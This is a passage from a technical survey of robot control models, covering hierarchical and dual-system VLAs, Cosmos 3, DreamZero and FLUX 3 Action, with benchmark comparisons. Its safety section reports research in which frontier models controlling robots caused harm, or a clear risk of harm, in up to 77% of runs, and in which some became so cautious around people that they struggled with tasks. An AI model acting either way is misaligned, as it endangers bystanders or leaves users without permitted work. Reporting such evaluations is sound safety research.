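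| Gemini Robotics 2 | hierarchical | a tool call with an instruction | ER 2 follows live video while the VLA moves | not necessary, since ER 2 can call any VLA |

GR00T N1 is NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, released in March 2025. Its slow part is a vision-language model, and its fast part produces movements by flow matching. NVIDIA changed how it trained the two parts in later versions. For N1.5, it froze the vision-language model and trained only the rest. N1.7 learned from 20,000 hours of first-person video of people.

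Figure, a humanoid robot company, made Helix. Its slow part has 7 billion weights and its fast part has 80 million. The fast part issues about 25 commands for every update from the slow part, so Figure trained the fast part on slightly outdated features from the slow one, to match what it would receive on the robot. Helix 02, from January 2026, added a third network that handles balance and runs 1,000 times per second.

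Surveys disagree about how to classify dual-system models. An earlier survey by Shao and colleagues counts them as a kind of monolithic model and reserves "hierarchical" for systems whose intermediate step a person can interpret. Kadam and Parsa put dual systems in a separate category, based on how the parts connect. They count π0 as monolithic because its action expert draws on every layer of the larger model, whereas in a dual system one network passes a single set of features to the other. Classifying models only by whether the control part has its own weights would put π0 with the dual systems.

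The VLA that a reasoning model calls as one tool may itself be two networks. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced DeepMind's original VLA, which ran partly in a data centre and partly on the robot. Together, the two parts responded in about a quarter of a second and supplied 50 commands per second. Kadam and Parsa note that DeepMind didn't describe how it connected or trained them.

### What a message can and cannot carry

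In a hierarchical design, everything the controller learns about the request has to fit into the message. If z is the message, the probability of an action is

p(a | o, ℓ) = Σ p_high(z | o, ℓ) · p_low(a | o, z), summed over every possible z

The controller's term contains z but not ℓ, the user's original words. In Kadam and Parsa's version, the planner also receives the history of camera images, while the controller receives only the current ones.

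The cup recordings show when a planner's message helps. A perfect imitator grasped the handle in 60% of attempts and left the cup upright in 74%. If the message is "pick up the cup", a controller trained on those recordings gets the same results, and the planner adds nothing. If the message is "take the cup by its handle" and the controller can follow it, the cup stays upright in 90% of attempts. The improvement comes from the planner choosing the better of two movements the controller had already learned, not from any change in the movements themselves.

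A message can also leave out something important. Suppose the user adds that the handle is cracked and the robot shouldn't touch it. If the planner again writes "pick up the cup", the controller still reaches for the handle 60% of the time. A monolithic policy would at least have the warning among its inputs. π0.7 reduces this risk by giving its VLA the overall task as well as the subtask and the pictures.

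One network can direct another with a drawn path instead of a sentence. In HAMSTER, which Kadam and Parsa describe, a vision-language model draws a path across the camera image for a second network to follow. Such paths are easy to label, so the vision-language model can learn from inexpensive recordings that differ from those of the robot it will direct. MolmoAct generates a path that a person can edit before the robot moves.

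### Comparisons on long tasks

DeepMind tested the Gemini Robotics 1.5 models on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. The VLA worked alone, directed by the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model, or directed by ER 1.5, that generation's reasoning model. The score gave partial credit for progress. The VLA scored at most 44% alone, even though it could write out its thoughts, but often came close to 80% with ER 1.5.

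This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because adding ER 1.5 also brought in a search tool, a longer memory and a larger model. Three of the tasks, including sorting rubbish and choosing food for someone with a nut allergy, required a web search, which the reasoning model could run. Two others required the robot to memorise a scene and restore it later. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the VLA as smaller and optimised mainly for movement.

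The comparison between the two reasoning models is cleaner, because the VLA was the same. DeepMind sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Under Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points. The VLA's failures also fell, although its weights hadn't changed. This may be chance, or ER 1.5 may have given the VLA instructions that were easier to carry out. If so, the failure categories aren't fully independent, and some failures that seem to be the controller's are caused by the wording of the planner's instructions.

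Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, from February 2025, put a separately trained planner above π0. The planner turned open-ended requests and spoken corrections into short commands for clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. It followed instructions over 40% more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same role, but it had trained on these kinds of robot scenes and GPT-4o had not, so the result reflects training data as much as planners. The two-part system also did better than a single policy trained on the same artificial conversations, but that test did not control for size, since the second network roughly doubled the number of weights.

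*OpenHelix* (2025) compares dual-system designs with one another, varying features such as how the slow network learns and how its output reaches the fast one. This helps an engineer who has already chosen a dual system, but it can't show whether that was the right choice.

Scores on RoboLab's 120 tasks suggest that the choice between a monolithic and a dual-system design matters less than other differences between models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.6, a dual-system model, completes 7.2% of attempts. The monolithic π0 completes 5.0%, and its successor π0.5, also monolithic and with the same number of weights, completes 28.0%. The difference between these two models from the same company is about ten times the difference between π0 and GR00T. The models also differ in their training data, so we can't use these scores to rank the designs.

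### Frontier models at the controls

General-purpose reasoning models can also move a robot without a VLA. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NVIDIA test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much higher success rate than π0.5 on the RoboLab tasks, but each call took about 285 times as long. If a VLA call takes a tenth of a second, a GPT-6 Astra call would take more than 28 seconds, and the object the robot is reaching for could move in that time.

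Engineers have tried to combine the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra with the speed of π0.5. At the robotics company Galbot, π0.5 proposed each chunk of actions and Astra accepted or corrected it, which substantially raised success in simulation. This reverses the usual hierarchy, in which the reasoning model goes first and the controller follows.

Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image generators, placed its own fast controller under frontier reasoning models and reports up to 53.64% more success per dollar. That figure is for the most favourable case, and lower cost alone could explain it. A cost reduction of about 35% would produce it with no change in the success rate. If the cost had halved, the same figure would mean that the success rate had fallen by 23%. The result supports the company's argument that fast control makes reasoning models cheaper to use on robots, but it doesn't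 establish that the combination completes more tasks.

### The case for each design

A monolithic policy has no interface where information can get lost. Training adjusts every part for the same purpose, so the visual features can adapt to the needs of movement. But each new chunk of actions requires a pass through the large network. The policy also doesn't have to produce a readable plan, although π0.5 generates a text subtask before acting and CoT-VLA generates an image.

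Dual systems keep most of the joint training and remove much of the delay. Helix can correct a slipping grasp 200 times per second because the network that makes the corrections is small. But the features this network receives are hundreds or thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so an engineer can record them but can't tell from them that the robot is about to lift the wrong cup.

Hierarchies have the advantage in training data because the planner can learn from text, photographs and videos without recorded motor commands, and the controller needs only recordings of short skills. Either part can also be replaced alone, so a laboratory that gets a new robot can retrain the VLA and keep the reasoning model. Parada reports that On-Device 2 usually adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. On a small arm called the SO101, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as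 training data increased, while its predecessor reached only 6.7%.

A hierarchy is limited by what its controller can do, however well the planner reasons. In DeepMind's tests, the new VLA succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A planner that doesn't account for this will write sensible instructions that the robot usually fails to carry out.

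### Refusing to call the controller

Because ER 2 moves the robot through tool calls, a developer can examine each instruction before anything happens. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the reasoning model itself does this. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating rules
- stopping the robot after a hardware fault or when a person comes too close
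- shielding the VLA from tasks that are impossible or too unlike its training
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

Shielding the VLA from requests it can't carry out makes sense only if it is separate from the reasoning model. If a user asks for a cup on a shelf that the arm can't reach, a VLA that outputs only actions can't decline in words and may reach for the shelf anyway. The reasoning model can reply that the shelf is too high, without calling the VLA.

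In its card for On-Device 2, DeepMind presents the lack of text output as a safety advantage, because a model that outputs only movements can't write offensive or dangerous text. It also recommends pairing VLAs with a reasoning model that can judge whether a task is safe, conventional software to prevent collisions, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. It also followed safety instructions and detected people better than ER 1.6 and other frontier models, though the starting point was low. *ARC* (2026) reports that on ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 benchmark whose test videos came from Google's video generator Veo, every major model broke physical constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary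 but insufficient, because a test of a model doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. The ER 2 card tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

Checking instructions also can't catch a danger that they don't mention. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one task, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster, and a laptop lies in between. The instruction is harmless, but the arm's path creates a risk. In another, a cat jumps into the laundry basket after the robot has lifted a dumbbell to put there. A reasoning model that had approved both instructions would have to detect the danger during the movement.

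Six frontier models, not including ER 2, controlled robots in these tests and caused harm, or a clear risk of it, in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs. On the physical robot, some of the models became so cautious around people that they struggled to do the task, though they had managed similar scenes in simulation.

For some rules, a few lines of ordinary software are a better safeguard than a reasoning model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) defines five rules that software can check from a robot's logs. One limits the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is within a metre, and another forbids movement when a person is within half a metre. The test allows 500 milliseconds for the connection when a language model in the cloud has to stop the robot. A robot moving at one metre per second covers half a metre in that time, the full distance set by the second rule. A simple monitor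 on the robot could immediately block a forbidden command, whichever of the three designs produced it.

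## Cosmos 3: pictures and actions from the same network

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 generates text, images, video, audio and robot actions. By contrast, the Gemini Robotics models make no pictures, and π0.7 gets its pictures from a separate network. The Cosmos 3 model card gives 31 May 2026 as the release date. In its announcement, NVIDIA advertised "one model checkpoint", meaning one saved set of weights. NVIDIA says earlier Cosmos releases used separate models to understand scenes and to generate them. How far Cosmos 3 is a single model depends on which outputs one compares.

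### The reasoner and the generator

The technical report, *Cosmos 3*, describes models in three sizes: Edge (4 billion weights), Nano (16 billion) and Super (64 billion). All three process a sequence in two parts. The first part contains text and any images the model has to understand. The second contains the images, video, audio and actions it has to generate, along with any it needs as a starting point.

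Each layer of the network has two complete sets of weights. NVIDIA calls one set the reasoner, which handles text, and the other the generator, which handles everything else. Both started as copies of the same vision-language model. The reasoner writes text one token at a time, and the generator removes noise from all its tokens together. BAGEL, the source of π0.7's goal images, has a similar structure but doesn't generate actions.

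The two sets of weights meet in the attention operation, where information flows only from the text to the generator. Generator tokens can use information from the text and from one another, while text tokens can use only earlier tokens in their own part. The words "a cup on a shelf" therefore shape the picture, but a half-finished picture can't influence the text. For Cosmos 3 to describe a picture it has just made, software must feed the finished picture back to the reasoner through a different encoder from the one used to generate it.

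### A movement as a token

An action token stands for the change between one video frame and the next. If T₁ and T₂ are matrices that give the gripper's position and orientation in two consecutive frames, the action is

ΔT = T₁⁻¹ · T₂

which is the movement from the first pose to the second, measured from the first. Cosmos 3 writes it as three numbers for displacement and six for rotation, and adds one for how far the gripper is open. Unlike RT-2, it doesn't sort these numbers into bins. A small matrix, different for each kind of robot, converts them into a vector of the size that the generator uses for image tokens, and another matrix converts the generator's output back into numbers.

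In the sequence, all the video tokens come before all the action tokens. Each token has a time coordinate, which places an action between two frames. The coordinates follow real time, so video, audio and actions stay aligned even if they have different rates.

NVIDIA counts many things as actions. Its 61,300 hours of action data are 67% first-person recordings of people's hands, 16% driving, 9% robots and 7.5% camera movements that software estimated from ordinary videos. The same kind of token can therefore describe a closing gripper, a turning car or a camera panning across an imaginary scene.

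### Clean and noisy tokens

What Cosmos 3 does depends on which tokens start as noise. The generator turns the noisy tokens into an output, using information from the clean ones. Training uses flow matching, as it does for π0.7's world model. In Cosmos 3, the noise level runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the network predicts the noise minus the clean value, and the loss covers only the tokens that started noisy.

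Suppose a recording contains three frames. The gripper is 40 mm left of a cup's handle in frame 0, at the handle in frame 1 and closed around it in frame 2. Action 1 is "move 40 mm right" and action 2 is "close the gripper". The prompt is "grasp the cup", except for the image generator, which receives "a cup on a counter".

| Use | Frame 0 | Frames 1 and 2 | Actions 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
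| Image generator | noisy | absent | absent | a picture of any cup on any counter |
| Video generator | clean | noisy | absent | a video of this gripper grasping this cup |
| Simulator (forward dynamics) | clean | noisy | clean | frames showing the result of these two actions |
| Inverse dynamics model | clean | clean | noisy | "40 mm to the right, then close" |
| Policy | clean | noisy | noisy | two actions and the frames expected to follow |

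The generator takes the action as input when it works as a simulator and produces it as output when it works as a policy. If 100 mm corresponds to a value of 1, the 40 mm movement is 0.4. The simulator receives 0.4 unchanged and must generate frames that fit it. If an engineer changes the value to 0.2, the new frames should show the gripper stopping halfway and closing on air. The policy must recover the value from a noisy token. With noise of −0.6 and a noise level of 0.5, the token holds 0.5 · (−0.6) + 0.5 · 0.4 = −0.1. A perfect network predicts the noise minus the action, −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, and the software recovers the action as −0.1 − 0.5 · (−1.0) = 0.4.

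Zhu and colleagues' network switches between uses in a similar way, but it replaces an unwanted variable with pure noise, whereas Cosmos 3 leaves that variable's tokens out of the sequence. Cosmos 3 also works at a much larger scale and adds ordinary image generation and sound.

NVIDIA first trained the generator on images, video and audio, then on a mixture in which a quarter of the data contained actions. After that, switching between rows of the table requires no change to the weights. A person or program chooses which tokens to supply and which to fill with noise, much as RT-2's software controlled whether the network could output words or only robot commands.

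### Cosmos 3 as an image generator

To get the best pictures, NVIDIA trained Super further on images alone and released the result as Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image. The table below shows the percentage of requirements that each model's pictures met on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow prompts. NVIDIA added the prompts about physical scenes, such as construction sites and moving fluids. The last column shows the score for accuracy of English lettering in the pictures.

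| Model | Original prompts | Physical scenes | English lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image | 93.3 | 89.5 | 80.9 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 85.2 | 89.6 | 66.8 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 87.3 | 82.1 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 92.8 | 89.7 | 59.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 89.8 | 85.6 | 74.7 |

The version of Super specialised for images scores about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image on prompts. Specialising raised Super's score on the original prompts by eight points but left its score on physical scenes unchanged. The general-purpose version did worse on the original prompts than FLUX.2-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. Gemini's lettering score is low partly because it often printed words in capitals, and ignoring that error raises the score to 76.0. Cosmos 3 was far behind other image generators at Chinese lettering.

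Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image ranked first among models with public weights and fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, where people vote between pictures. NVIDIA entered it as part of a system that also used two other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 expanded each request, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the flaws in the resulting picture, and GPT-5.5 then rewrote the prompt, up to twice. The system submitted the picture that Gemini scored highest. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well Cosmos 3 would have done alone.

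### Cosmos 3 as a robot controller

NVIDIA made the released robot policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, by training Nano further on the DROID recordings, which all come from one type of robot arm. The policy takes three camera views and the current joint positions. It predicts 32 sets of target joint positions, which cover about two seconds of movement, and video of that movement. To save time, the software never converts the predicted video from its compressed form into visible pictures.

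NVIDIA tested it on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks with three wordings of each instruction. All the policies had trained on DROID. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Vague instruction | Default instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 policy | 20.6 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| Cosmos 3 policy without the earlier action training | 16.7 | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| π0.5 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
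| DreamZero | 14.9 | 25.7 | 23.9 |

The version in the second row was trained on images, video and audio, but on no actions before DROID. With default instructions, it only equalled π0.5, a model about a fifth of its size. Most of the Cosmos 3 policy's lead came from the 61,300 hours of varied action data. Being able to generate pictures and video was evidently not enough to beat a good VLA, at least on this benchmark.

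On LIBERO's long tasks, the earlier action training mainly saved time. After 500 training steps, success was 24.6% with it and zero without it, but after 2,000 steps the figures were 97.4% and 95.2%.

The evidence from physical robots is weaker. The Cosmos 3 policy led the RoboArena leaderboard on 30 May 2026 with 1,870 points, ahead of Spirit v1.6 with 1,785. Its score was based on only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122 points, more than its 85-point lead.

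### Whether the uses help one another

If drawing frames and choosing actions rely on the same knowledge, training on both should improve each. *Cosmos 3* tests this in an appendix on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. NVIDIA trained three copies of the smallest model for 2,000 steps each, one as a simulator, one as an inverse dynamics model and one as a policy. It trained a fourth copy on all three uses for 6,000 steps.

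The combined model was better than the specialists at handling actions. Its inverse dynamics error was 72% lower, and as a policy it covered 77.3% of the target with the block, compared with 74.1% for the specialist. It was worse at predicting frames, with a squared pixel error about 23% higher. NVIDIA concludes that the uses share helpful structure. However, each use got the same number of training steps in both setups, so the combined model's weights received three times as many updates as any specialist's. A policy trained alone for 6,000 steps might have matched the combined model, but NVIDIA didn't test one.

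Another experiment shows that the generator benefits from the reasoner's training, even though the reasoner's weights produce no pictures. NVIDIA trained two new generators in the same way but paired one with the original Qwen3-VL and the other with NVIDIA's own reasoner, which had additional training on robots and driving. The second generator's videos of robots scored 71.3 for accuracy, compared with 66.5 for the first.

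NVIDIA also checked whether the policy's frames agree with its actions. It ran each predicted action chunk in the RoboLab simulator and compared the simulated video with the predicted one. The typical pixel error was about 7% of the brightness range for a fixed camera and 14% for the camera on the robot's wrist. The fixed-camera error is close to that of Cosmos 3 when trained only as a simulator. NVIDIA calls the agreement between the predicted and simulated videos strong.

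That may be too generous, because a copy of the starting frame might score nearly as well, as with dVLA's pictures, and NVIDIA reports no score for such a copy. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the robot relied on the predicted frames, since the network could derive both the frames and the actions from the same internal plan. Only an experiment that alters or removes the frames can show whether the robot relies on them.

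### How much of Cosmos 3 is one network

Text and pictures come from different weights. NVIDIA froze the reasoner while training the generator, and text tokens can't use information from generator tokens. Deleting the generator would therefore leave a vision-language model that writes the same text as before. The generator depends on the reasoner for access to the prompt, so deleting the reasoner would do more damage.

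Pictures and actions share weights because image, video, audio and action tokens all pass through the same generator layers. Only the small conversions at the input and output differ. The base model therefore has no separate block of layers that an engineer could delete to remove its ability to act, as π0 has in its action expert. In RT-2, by contrast, commands shared weights with text, and the network couldn't produce images.

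The claim that one checkpoint produces both pictures and actions is weaker for the results NVIDIA advertises. The best image generator, with 64 billion weights, started from the Super checkpoint, while the robot policy, with 16 billion, started from Nano. NVIDIA also replaced the robot policy's action encoder and decoder, because the policy outputs joint positions instead of gripper movements. NVIDIA reports no robot success rate for Super and doesn't say how well the robot policy can still generate a picture from a prompt.

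The two specialists share a design, a training recipe and a large part of their training data. The base versions of Nano and Super can each generate images and predict actions with a single set of weights. Nobody has yet shown that one Cosmos 3 checkpoint can match the specialists at both.

### Joint denoising in DreamZero

DreamZero, which NVIDIA researchers presented in February 2026, has a narrower purpose. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion weights, and trained it to denoise frames and actions together. They added little besides encoders for joint positions and actions, and a decoder for actions. According to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), the action input has 32 numbers per time step, which its encoder expands to the 5,120 that the video network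 uses for each token.

Ye and colleagues point out that this joint prediction amounts to UniPi's two steps. DreamZero does both in one network, so training can adjust them together. In DreamZero's basic training, the frames and actions of a chunk always have the same noise level, so the training includes no examples with clean actions and noisy frames. Cosmos 3 learns to work as a simulator from such examples.

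To control a robot in real time, the researchers made DreamZero 38 times faster, enough to produce about seven action chunks per second. They report that it made more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. Adding 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of another robot to the training data, both without recorded commands, improved performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms.

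Its advantage over VLAs is less consistent in other tests. DreamZero scored slightly below π0.5 on RoboLab, as the table above shows. On RoboArena's physical robots it was well ahead, with 1,732 points to 1,555, and both scores were based on more than 200 comparisons.

*Action Images* (2026) argues that DreamZero's added action components leave much of the video generator's knowledge unused. Its own system draws each action as a set of images from several viewpoints, which together specify the gripper's position and rotation and whether it is open. The video generator therefore outputs only images, some of which are robot commands, and needs no action encoder or decoder.

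### Frames that cannot depend on actions

UD-VLA, from late 2025, comes closer than Cosmos 3 to using one format for everything. It converts text, images and actions into tokens from a single vocabulary, using FAST for the actions (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Diffusion VLA*). Like dVLA, it starts with the future image and the actions blank and fills them in together, with no separate expert for either. Text is only an input.

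Unlike dVLA, UD-VLA restricts what each token can draw on. If v and a are the partly blank image and actions, v′ and a′ are the same after one more step, and c is the instruction and current camera image, then

p(v′, a′ | v, a, c) = p(v′ | v, c) · p(a′ | v, a, c)

Chen and colleagues made the actions depend on the image, but not the reverse, so that early, inaccurate guesses about the actions wouldn't spoil the image. They report top results on several simulated benchmarks and four times the speed of models that generate one token at a time.

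The restriction has drawbacks that the UD-VLA paper doesn't discuss. UD-VLA can't serve as a simulator, because changing an action has no effect on the frame. It also lacks a possible safety benefit of dVLA, whose pictures showed the failure in two failed attempts. If UD-VLA produces a good picture but a bad movement, the picture will still show success.

### Three experts, or a choice of order

Unlike Cosmos 3, *UniWAM* (October 2026) uses different weights to produce pictures and actions. It connects a vision-language model, a video generator and an action predictor through shared attention. Questions about images train only the vision-language model, about 5,000 hours of human video train that model and the video generator, and about 5,000 hours of robot recordings train all three.

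UniWAM does not train its action predictor on human video because estimates of hand movements are imprecise. NVIDIA made the opposite choice for Cosmos 3, where two thirds of the action data comes from human hands. UniWAM also adds noise to the future frames during the final stage of training, so that the action predictor learns to use their general content and not rely on fine detail.

Since these systems differ in their data, size and starting models, comparing their scores can't show which way of connecting frames and actions works best. Researchers at Stanford built *OpenWAM* (2026) to vary only that connection. (A different project, also called *OpenWAM* (2026), appeared a month earlier and studies how to pretrain such models.) Stanford's framework keeps one video model fixed and can generate the video first, the actions first, both together or each without access to the other. According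 to its project page, separately trained dynamics models can also link video and actions.

If the model generates the video first, as UniPi does, the frames can guide the movement. If it generates the actions first, the frames can't guide them, but they show the movement's predicted result, which could support the kind of safety check that dVLA's pictures suggested.

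## FLUX 3 Action: an image company's model turned into a robot controller

NVIDIA designed Cosmos 3 with robots in mind, but Black Forest Labs, a German company, is known for image generators. Its FLUX models supply features in Adobe Photoshop. In July 2026 it released FLUX 3, which generates images, video and sound. In September it released FLUX 3 Action, a robot policy with 7 billion weights derived from FLUX 3. The changes and retraining this required give a rough measure of how much an image generator differs from a robot controller.

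### What FLUX 3 had already learned

FLUX 3 is a single transformer trained jointly on images, video and audio. It makes clips with sound that last up to 20 seconds. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) reports early comparisons in which people preferred the model's videos to Runway Gen-4.5's 77% of the time and to Seedance 2.0's 52% of the time.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* reports that learning to predict video took over 95% of the computation. Audio took much less, and the company expected the same of actions, since both are small signals closely tied to what the camera sees. A single frame of 720p video holds about 2.8 million colour values, while FLUX 3 Action describes the movements of most robots with 50 numbers per step.

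Part of FLUX 3's conversion from a creative tool to a robot controller happened before anyone added actions. Its training data included hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, besides tens of millions of hours of general video. Its training method, Self-Flow, was designed to produce internal features that other components could use, as well as good-looking output. In Black Forest Labs' experiments, a robot policy built on a Self-Flow model reached a given success rate in half the training steps.

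Image generators can also become robot controllers once they train on robot data. In a press release from Black Forest Labs (2026), chief executive Robin Rombach overstates the case for moving to video when he says that "a model that only learns images can only generate images." Yu and colleagues' policy built on an image generator reached 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. The Hugging Face model card *ImageWAM-FLUX.2-4B* describes a version of Black Forest Labs' own still-image editor with an added action expert. After pretraining on a large robot dataset, the model learned three tasks on a two-armed robot from 300 recordings, less than two hours of movement in total.

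### Four stages of conversion

Black Forest Labs turned the video model into a policy in stages:

1. Pretraining on images, video and audio gave the model its general knowledge of how scenes look and change.
2. Joint video-action training mixed the original data with video that came with recorded actions. The actions came from video games, people's hands, portable grippers and remotely controlled robots with 14 kinds of body.
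3. Fine-tuning adapted the model to one robot and its commands. For RoboLab, this was the robot arm in the DROID recordings.
4. Distillation trained faster versions to reproduce the output of the slower one.

The conversion needed few new parts. The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long* describes a shared transformer with separate encoders and decoders for images, video, audio and actions. Actions therefore go through the same transformer that makes videos. FLUX 3 Action still predicts video and movement together, as DreamZero and the Cosmos 3 policy do.

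The data mattered more. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action, un modèle d'action* (2026), an automated French news summary, reports that a model trained only on DROID completed less than 1% of RoboLab attempts, and that pretraining raised this to 11.6%. The released model completes about 42%. If the 11.6% model went straight from general pretraining to DROID, as it seems, joint training on many kinds of action accounts for most of the final success rate. NVIDIA found a smaller gain of the same kind for Cosmos 3. Starting from a model that could make convincing videos worked much better than starting from random weights, but the result was still a poor robot controller.

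### Distillation for speed

Predicting video along with actions is expensive. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, the Cosmos 3 policy needs about 4.7 times as much computing time per second of movement as π0.5. One cause is guidance, a technique from image generation that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. The network usually runs twice at every denoising step, with and without the prompt, and software exaggerates the difference:

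v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance strength w of 3 gives 0.5. Guidance distillation trains a network to output 0.5 directly, so it runs once per step instead of twice. This made FLUX 3 Action 1.8 to 2 times faster and, as Le Fil IA reports, slightly more successful. Another version goes from noise to finished video and actions in a single step, but its success rate is about four percentage points lower.

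| Policy | Weights (billions) | RoboLab success | Computing time per second of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 7 | 42.2% | 0.048 s |
| FLUX 3 Action, single-step | 7 | 37.9% | 0.015 s |
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | 16 | 36.8% | 0.150 s |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 28.0% | 0.032 s |

These are Black Forest Labs' figures for the B200, with 8-bit weights for every model except π0.5, which uses 16-bit weights. The company's main figure for the single-step version is slightly higher, at 38.3%.

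The single-step version uses less than half of π0.5's computing time per second of movement because it plans further ahead. Both take about 0.03 seconds to produce a plan, but the single-step version's plan covers 2.13 seconds of movement, while π0.5's covers one second. The single-step version therefore doesn't respond any faster, and a robot that carries out its whole plan moves for twice as long before using a new camera image.

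### The RoboLab lead

NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard lists FLUX 3 Action, with no version given, at 515 successes in 1,200 attempts, or 42.9%. This is compatible with the 42.2% in the table, because a score from 1,200 attempts has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. FLUX 3 Action's six-point lead over the Cosmos 3 policy is too large to put down to chance, but the single-step version's lead of one or two points could be due to chance.

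FLUX 3 Action's lead also depends on the kind of task. On instructions about relations between objects, such as counting and position, it succeeded in 208 of 420 attempts and the Cosmos 3 policy in 207. On tasks that depend on colour, size or the kind of object, FLUX 3 Action led by 35.6% to 26.1%. Its training on pictures might explain the larger lead on these tasks, though the two models differ in many other ways.

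Le Fil IA also reports that the company Positronic Robotics ran a blind test on a physical arm. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, the Cosmos 3 policy in 27 and π0.5 in 13. This supports the advantage over π0.5, but the one-trial difference between the two video-based policies is too small to show which is better.

FLUX 3 Action led the leaderboard at its release, but by early December it was tied for sixth place. The new leader, AMP1, which NVIDIA lists as an agentic language model, succeeded in 86.0% of attempts. BiMind v0.5, a VLA with 8 billion weights, reached 49.2%. A video generator is therefore a good starting point for a robot policy, but other approaches now do better on this benchmark.

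### FLUX-mimic and Praxis-1

Black Forest Labs and the Swiss company mimic robotics built a second policy, FLUX-mimic, on an early version of FLUX 3. A small action decoder takes features from the middle of the video network and turns them into movement, much as in Liang and colleagues' Video Policy. With the FLUX weights frozen, this decoder beat earlier VLAs in Black Forest Labs' tests, and training both parts together worked even better. In the frozen version, the same weights make videos and inform the robot's movements, and only the decoder is new.

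Liang and colleagues' frozen video generator succeeded only 9% of the time until they trained it on robot videos. FLUX 3 had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of object handling, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models.

Audi has tested FLUX-mimic on jobs such as sorting parts into trays, fitting electronic control units into tight fixtures and handling flexible seals and cables. An Audi manager praised the robots' work with soft parts. The complete system reacts in 101 milliseconds. Mimic says a new task takes 30 minutes of demonstrations, compared with about 30 hours for previous systems (Payne, 2026, *Audi tests Mimic video-based factory automation*). It also reports a 95% success rate for grasping and sorting parts (All About Industries, *"FLUX-mimic" by Mimic Robotics ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills*). These figures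 come from the supplier and describe training for chosen tasks, which is easier than handling an unfamiliar request.

Runway, known for commercial video generation, made a similar move. *Praxis-1* presents an open-weight WAM that uses the company's video pretraining for robot control. *Runway* (Germanidis), a sponsored essay that the company's co-chief executive co-wrote, dates the model's announcement to 30 September 2026. The essay says Praxis-1 is built on the same pretrained network as Runway's video model and its model for generating screen interfaces, with different further training for each. Robot developers can adapt Praxis-1 to their own machines.

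Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of the 1,200 RoboLab attempts, which is 40 more successes than FLUX 3 Action had in the same 1,200. Praxis-1 has 27.3 billion weights, almost four times as many as FLUX 3 Action.

### Whether learning to act damages the video model

Black Forest Labs, Rombach's company, maintains that pictures and actions don't need separate foundations. In a large training run, it added action prediction to FLUX 3 and asked people to rate the model's videos. Ratings fell by up to 10% at first but returned to their previous level after 3,500 steps, and the model could also predict actions by then.

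Guo, Yan and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion about policies of this kind. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, argue that adding action components carelessly can badly damage a video model's ability to generalise, so that in an unfamiliar scene it predicts the wrong motion and the robot carries out that motion. They did not test this themselves. They rely on Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, who set out two ways of training such a policy. In joint training, the network minimises

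loss = action loss + λ · video loss

where λ sets the weight of the video loss. Corrections from the action loss can then change the video model. The alternative is to train the video model alone, freeze it and train only the action part. Freezing protects the video model from an untrained action part, the same danger that Kadam and Parsa describe for vision-language models.

These findings are compatible because the ratings of FLUX 3 cover general videos, and a model can still make attractive ones while mispredicting how a gripper will move in a new kitchen. FLUX 3 Action's joint training also kept the original data in the mixture, whereas many research policies train on a few robot tasks.

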